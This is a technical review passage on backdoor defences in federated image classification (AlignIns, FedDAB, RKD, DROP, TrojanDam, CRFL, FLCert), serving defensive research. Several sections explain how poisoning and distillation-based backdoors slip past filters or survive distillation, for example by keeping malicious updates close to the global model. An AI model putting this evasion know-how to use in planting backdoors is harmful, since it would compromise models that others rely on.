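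The tests of AlignIns did not include a distillation-based attack, but ADVKD affects a kind of sign agreement very close to the one AlignIns measures. Wang and colleagues found that most ADVKD-REG updates broadly agreed in sign with honest updates on the model's 1,000 largest parameters. AlignIns checks signs on the parameters that changed most, which may not be the same ones. Measuring how often ADVKD updates pass this check would show whether the similarity matters for the defence.

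### Making honest clients more alike

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a defence called FedDAB in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*. It keeps the sign check and also changes how honest clients train. FedDAB adds a term to each client's loss that pulls the features of its images towards those the global model computes, and away from those the client's previous model computes. Zhang and colleagues expect this to make honest updates more alike on non-IID data, so that malicious ones stand out.

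The server then computes the average cosine similarity between each update and all the others. Its sign check also uses the previous three rounds, both for the majority and for each client. As in AlignIns, the server rejects updates far from the median and limits the length of the rest.

The contrastive term helped in most tests. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-100 with 30% of clients malicious, averaged over four attacks and two degrees of skew.

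| Checks used by the server | Without the contrastive term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to other updates | 15.2% | 9.2% |
| Similarity, and signs of all parameters | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| Similarity, and signs of the half that changed most | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The full defence kept average attack success rates between 0.5% and 5.0% in further tests on three datasets, with more skewed data and 30% to 50% of clients malicious.

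FedDAB is anomaly detection with an added step to make honest clients more uniform. It assumes that most clients are honest, and its robustness theorem requires fewer than a third to be malicious. When 70% were malicious, average attack success rates rose to about 14%. That is lower than expected from a rule that treats the median client as honest, and the reason is unclear.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested ordinary poisoning, DBA, Neurotoxin and PGD, but no distillation-based attack. The contrastive term keeps honest clients' features close to the global model's, but SPA, one such attack, does the same for the features of its trigger-free images. If honest and malicious clients both stay close to the global model, the term may bring their updates closer together instead of separating them.

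### A test planted by the server

In *BackdoorIndicator* (2024), the server trains the global model to give chosen labels to out-of-distribution images, which are unlike those in the main task, before sending the model to clients. Honest training tends to erase this artificial task, but training a backdoor with the same target label tends to preserve it, because triggered images are also unlike ordinary ones. The server therefore tests each returned model on its out-of-distribution images and rejects any model that still gives them the chosen labels too often.

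This defence differs from AlignIns and FedDAB because the server checks each model against a known test instead of comparing it with other clients' models, so malicious clients cannot shift the standard by outnumbering honest ones. But the server still treats an unusual response as evidence of tampering, so it needs a threshold that honest clients will not cross.

Distillation could help or hurt this test. A malicious client that uses the global model as its teacher may preserve more of the planted task, which would make it easier to catch. Honest clients that distil from the global model to reduce drift might trigger false alarms for the same reason. In the only known trial of a distillation-based attack against BackdoorIndicator, SPA evaded detection almost every time.

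### Why a student may not learn the backdoor

A server can also use distillation as a defence, by training a student on clean images to match a possibly backdoored teacher. Jha, Hayase and Oh measured the effect on CIFAR-10, outside federated learning, in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023). The backdoor success rate was 99.9% for the teacher and 0.20% for the student. The student was also slightly more accurate on ordinary images, at 94.4% compared with 93.9%.

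The likely reason is that the student is not trained on images containing the trigger. The teacher's scores for a clean photograph of a cat reflect how much it resembles a dog or a truck, but they usually contain little information about how the teacher would classify the photograph with a pattern added in the corner. The student is therefore unlikely to learn to connect that pattern with any class.

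However, a student model can learn to recognise inputs that were missing from its training data. Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise 3s from the teacher's scores on images of other digits. A backdoor should therefore transfer more easily if it affects the teacher's outputs on clean images.

Whether distillation removes a backdoor also depends on the student's initial parameters. A new student learns only from the teacher, so it may not learn the backdoor. If the server starts from a backdoored model instead, distillation on clean images may not remove the backdoor. A student that starts with the teacher's parameters already gives the same outputs as the teacher on every image, including triggered ones, so distillation doesn't change it.

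### RKD selects models before distilling them

Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, combine distillation with filtering. Their defence, RKD, works as follows:

1. The server computes the cosine similarity between each client's model and the global model, then groups these numbers with HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that FLAME uses. It keeps the group with the highest average similarity.
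2. It takes the median of each parameter within that group and discards models that lie too far from the result.
3. It averages the remaining models to create the student.
4. It runs the same models on unlabelled images, averages their logits and trains the student to match the resulting soft targets.

Alharbi and colleagues ran tests on CIFAR-10, EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 30 clients, of which 20%, 40% or 60% were malicious. They report accuracy above 80% and attack success rates below 17%. The server's images amounted to 16% of the training data, which would be 8,000 images for CIFAR-10.

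RKD's first step depends on telling models apart, and it favours models close to the global one. If the global parameters have length 10 and all updates are at right angles to them, an honest update of length 1 produces a model with a cosine similarity of 0.9950 to the global model, while a malicious update of length 0.2 produces one with 0.9998. If the malicious models form their own group, RKD keeps that group and discards the honest ones. A distillation-based attack that keeps its model close to the global one could benefit from this rule.

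The minimum group size makes this more likely. For $N$ clients in round $r$, the server uses

$$Q = \max(2,\ \lceil 0.2N - r\rceil)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 30 clients, $Q$ starts at 6 and reaches 2 by the fifth round, since the count starts at zero. From then on, two similar models can form a group. Yet when Alharbi and colleagues fixed $Q$ at 2 throughout training, the attack success rate was high. They report that the changing value works better, but their explanation, that it excludes malicious updates while keeping most honest ones, does not address the fact that it soon becomes 2 as well.

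Removing parts of RKD showed that filtering provides most of the protection. Distillation alone worked reasonably well when 20% of clients were malicious, but its protection dropped sharply at 40%. Clustering and selection without distillation kept the attack success rate low, but accuracy was about 20% lower. Distillation therefore mainly restored accuracy after filtering. This fits the way RKD creates its student, because if a backdoor passes the filter, the student starts with part of it already in its parameters.

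RKD could also hinder ADVKD because the server does not send the next global model to clients it considers malicious, so they continue from their own models. An ADVKD client would then lack an up-to-date teacher, but an honest client that the server misjudged would also fall behind. In a variant, the server sends suspected clients the global model with a tiny amount of noise added, which would still be a usable teacher.

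Alharbi and colleagues tested RKD against the anti-distillation backdoor attack (ADBA), which tries to make a backdoor survive distillation, but not against ADVKD or SPA. They report that RKD resisted ADBA on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. ADBA does not use the global model's outputs to make an update look benign, so it targets a different stage of the defence. It was also developed for centralised training and had to be adapted to federated learning.

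### DROP rebuilds the model on synthetic images

In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) present a three-stage defence that uses distillation against backdoors that get past the filter. They studied attacks that poison very little data and affect only one class, such as making the model classify planes with a trigger as horses.

The server first sorts updates into two groups by Euclidean distance. Each update starts as its own group, and the server repeatedly merges the two groups, $A$ and $B$, for which this cost is lowest:

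$$d(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2$$

Here $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the group sizes, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are their average updates. If two averages are 2 apart, the formula gives 2 for merging two single updates and 20 for merging two groups of ten. Lone outliers therefore tend to join a group before large groups join each other. The server always stops at two groups and treats the smaller one as suspicious, even in rounds without an attack.

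The second stage keeps a penalty score for each client. A suspicious update raises the score, an apparently honest one lowers it, and the server excludes clients whose score is above zero. If the penalty is 2 points and the reward is 1, a client with a clean record that sends one suspicious update must then send two apparently honest ones before its updates count again.

This is meant to help in rounds where malicious clients outnumber honest ones. Syros and colleagues estimate that this happens in about a third of rounds if the server picks 20 of 100 clients and 40 are malicious. Their estimate is too high because they treat an upper limit on the probability as a lower one. The true figure is about one in ten.

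In the third stage, a generator network creates synthetic images, starting from a small set of clean ones. The server averages the logits that the accepted client models produce for the synthetic images and trains a clone of the global model to match the averages. The clean set can be smaller than one client's dataset.

The table compares attack success rates on IID CIFAR-10 data with 20% of clients malicious. DROPlet is a version of DROP without distillation.

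| Poisoned data | No defence | FLAME | DROPlet | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 85.5% | 88.7% | 91.3% | 1.3% |
| 2.5% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 98.4% | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Clustering and penalties were enough to stop the attacks at the two higher poisoning rates. Only distillation stopped the attack that poisoned the least data, but it lowered accuracy from 87.6% without a defence to 76.1%. On EMNIST, DROP reduced the attack success rate from 98.5% to 0.75% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

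The researchers also varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over local data. Across ten combinations on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate with DROP averaged 1.93%, but accuracy ranged from 62.6% to 80.5%, compared with 83.0% to 89.0% without a defence.

Distillation restores accuracy in RKD, where the filter does most to stop the attack. Distillation lowers accuracy in DROP but removes a backdoor that passed the filter. The defences also differ in the students' starting points and the images used for distillation, which may partly explain the contrast, but neither paper tests this.

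DROP largely failed on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. With a Dirichlet $\alpha$ of 1, 10 and 100, the attack succeeded 88.7%, 93.0% and 80.6% of the time. An $\alpha$ of 100 gives clients almost equal shares of every class, so severe skew cannot explain the failure. Syros and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of the CIFAR-10 task, but DROP worked on the same task when the data were IID. On EMNIST, the attack's success rate was 16.5% at an $\alpha$ of 1 and below 5% at the other two values.

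No test of DROP used a distillation-based attack. The closest attack tested was Chameleon, which, like SPA, makes the features of poisoned images similar to those of genuine target-class images. On IID CIFAR-10 data, Chameleon succeeded 100% of the time without a defence and at most 1.8% of the time against DROP. This suggests that DROP might also resist SPA, but SPA also optimises its trigger to exploit weaknesses in the global model. A student could acquire the same weaknesses from ordinary training, even if it learned nothing from the poisoned updates.

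### Backdoors built to survive distillation

Some attacks create the traces that an ordinary backdoor lacks. ADBA trains its backdoor with a stand-in student and adjusts the trigger so that the student learns it. Jha and colleagues showed that labels alone can carry a backdoor. They searched for incorrect labels that would make training on clean images change the parameters much as training on triggered images would.

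On CIFAR-10, changing 1,000 of the 50,000 labels produced an attack success rate of 99.4% when the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the image. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than two percentage points. The user had full control over the training images, and none of them contained the trigger. A version for distillation, which changes soft targets instead of hard labels, was stronger and reliably passed a backdoor to the student model.

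The result depends on the trigger. With the same number of changed labels, the success rate was only 21.2% for a trigger that alters three pixels, so small, localised patterns may be harder to transfer through clean images. The ADVKD experiments use pixel patterns of this kind, but nobody appears to have measured whether an ADVKD backdoor survives distillation.

These attackers also had more control than a malicious client has against RKD or DROP. Jha and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses the student's labels or supplies its only teacher. In RKD and DROP, the server averages the outputs of several models, so an attacker's influence depends on how many malicious models pass the filter. The 0.20% result shows that distillation can remove an ordinary backdoor, but does not guarantee that distillation will remove one designed to survive it.

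### When clients exchange outputs

In some federated systems, clients send the server their models' outputs on a shared set of images instead of the models' parameters. The server combines these outputs, and clients train on the result. An attacker therefore cannot hide a backdoor in millions of parameters, but each client directly influences the soft targets that the others learn from.

Averaging the clients' predictions reduces any one client's influence on the labels. If nine clients give a cat photograph a 90% chance of being a cat and a tenth gives it 0%, the average is still 81%. But Jha and colleagues found that false labels on 2% of images can be enough to plant a backdoor, so a server cannot assume that training is safe because the shared images are clean. Their attacker had complete control over the final labels, which a single client in a group of ten does not have.

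A server cannot apply Krum or norm clipping to parameters that clients do not send, but it could apply similar rules to their models' outputs. FedRAD, for example, gives more weight to client models that often produce the median prediction. Alharbi and colleagues argue that such methods remain vulnerable unless the server also excludes outliers. Excluding outliers again causes problems with non-IID data, because an honest client with few images of cats may also give unusual predictions for them.

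RKD and DROP are less exposed to this problem because the server receives whole models and runs them itself, so a client cannot report outputs that its model does not produce. If the server keeps its images private, the client also does not know exactly which ones the server will use.

### Hardening the model during training

*TrojanDam* (2025) tries to prevent backdoors by leaving less room for them in the model. It starts from the idea that backdoors succeed partly because they use redundant neurons, which contribute little to the main task. Honest updates barely change those neurons, so they do not counteract malicious updates.

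The server trains the global model on out-of-distribution images with assigned labels, and keeps adding new images. This training uses the model's redundant neurons. If a malicious client trains the same neurons for a backdoor, its updates conflict with the server's training, and the two effects partly cancel. The server does not need to identify malicious clients.

TrojanDam is a promising response to one weakness of distillation, because it tries to occupy parameters that matter little for ordinary images, and an ADVKD backdoor may end up in those parameters. However, it relies on the server's images activating the same neurons as an unknown trigger, and a network can respond to unusual inputs in many ways. SPA makes a match less likely by giving triggered images features like those of ordinary target-class images. No test of TrojanDam against ADVKD or SPA is known.

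### What a certificate guarantees

Certified defences come with a proof that an attack within stated limits cannot change the model's answer to a particular input. In *CRFL* (2021), one such defence, the server combines the updates in each round, clips the norm of the global model's parameters and adds Gaussian noise. After training, it makes many noisy copies of the final model and returns the answer that most of them give.

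Noise helps because it makes two similar models hard to distinguish. Suppose an attack moves the final parameters by a distance $d$, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for each parameter. The share of noisy copies that give a particular answer can then change by at most

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. If $d$ is half of $\sigma$, the limit is 19.7 percentage points. An answer with 80% of the votes before the attack would keep at least 60.3%, so it would still win. *CRFL* applies a more elaborate version of this reasoning to the whole training process.

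If distillation keeps a malicious model's parameters close to an honest model's, the attacker can get past Krum more easily, but the noisy vote is also less likely to change, which helps the defender. It is hard to add enough noise for a large network without ruining it. In the FLAME tests, noise strong enough to remove a backdoor by itself also greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

The certificate in *CRFL* covers backdoors of limited size. The limit depends on the size of the trigger, the share of poisoned data, the number of malicious clients and how much they scale their updates. The proof also relies on mathematical conditions that suit simple models. The experiments used logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, and the certificate does not cover networks such as ResNet-18.

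*CRFL* predates ADVKD and SPA, so its experiments include neither. Its proof assumes an attacker who trains in the usual way on altered data and may then enlarge the update. A client that adds a distillation term changes the training procedure, so the published certificate would not automatically apply, even if the update were small.

*FLCert* (2022) offers a certificate that holds whatever malicious clients send. One version divides the clients into separate groups, trains a model for each group and takes a majority vote. Suppose 100 clients are split into 20 groups and, without an attack, 15 models would call an image a cat, four a dog and one a truck. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, so five such clients could at worst change the vote to 10 for cat and nine for dog, and the answer would still be cat. Six could change the answer to dog, by nine votes to 10.

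This guarantee would also cover ADVKD and SPA, because it holds even if every group containing an attacker is completely corrupted. No test against either attack is known, but none is needed within the certified limit. However, each model learns from only five clients, which usually lowers accuracy and makes the vote closer, particularly on non-IID data. The certificate also applies to one image at a time. If the vote on another image is 11 to 9, a single malicious client can produce a tie.

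### What each defence requires

The table compares the main assumptions. The last column refers to tests against ADVKD or SPA.

| Defence | Data the server needs | Access to individual updates | Honest majority | Tested against distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignIns | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| FedDAB | None | Yes, with a history for each client | Yes | No |
| BackdoorIndicator | Out-of-distribution images | Yes | Not for the test itself | Yes, SPA succeeded |
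| RKD | Unlabelled images like the clients' | Yes | At least among the models it selects | No, only ADBA |
| DROP | A few clean images | Yes, with a history for each client | Yes, over many rounds | No |
| TrojanDam | Out-of-distribution images | Not for the hardening itself | Not for the hardening itself | No known test |
| CRFL | None | No | No, but the certificate limits the attack's size | No |
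| FLCert | None | No, each group's total is enough | No, but each vote limits the number of attackers | No known test |

FedDAB and DROP keep a history of each client, so the server has to recognise the same client from one round to the next, and clients cannot stay anonymous. An attacker who can create new identities could also escape a bad record by returning as a new client. AlignIns evaluates each round separately, and Xu and colleagues assume that clients send their updates anonymously. CRFL avoids both problems because the server needs only the combined update, which makes it compatible with secure aggregation.
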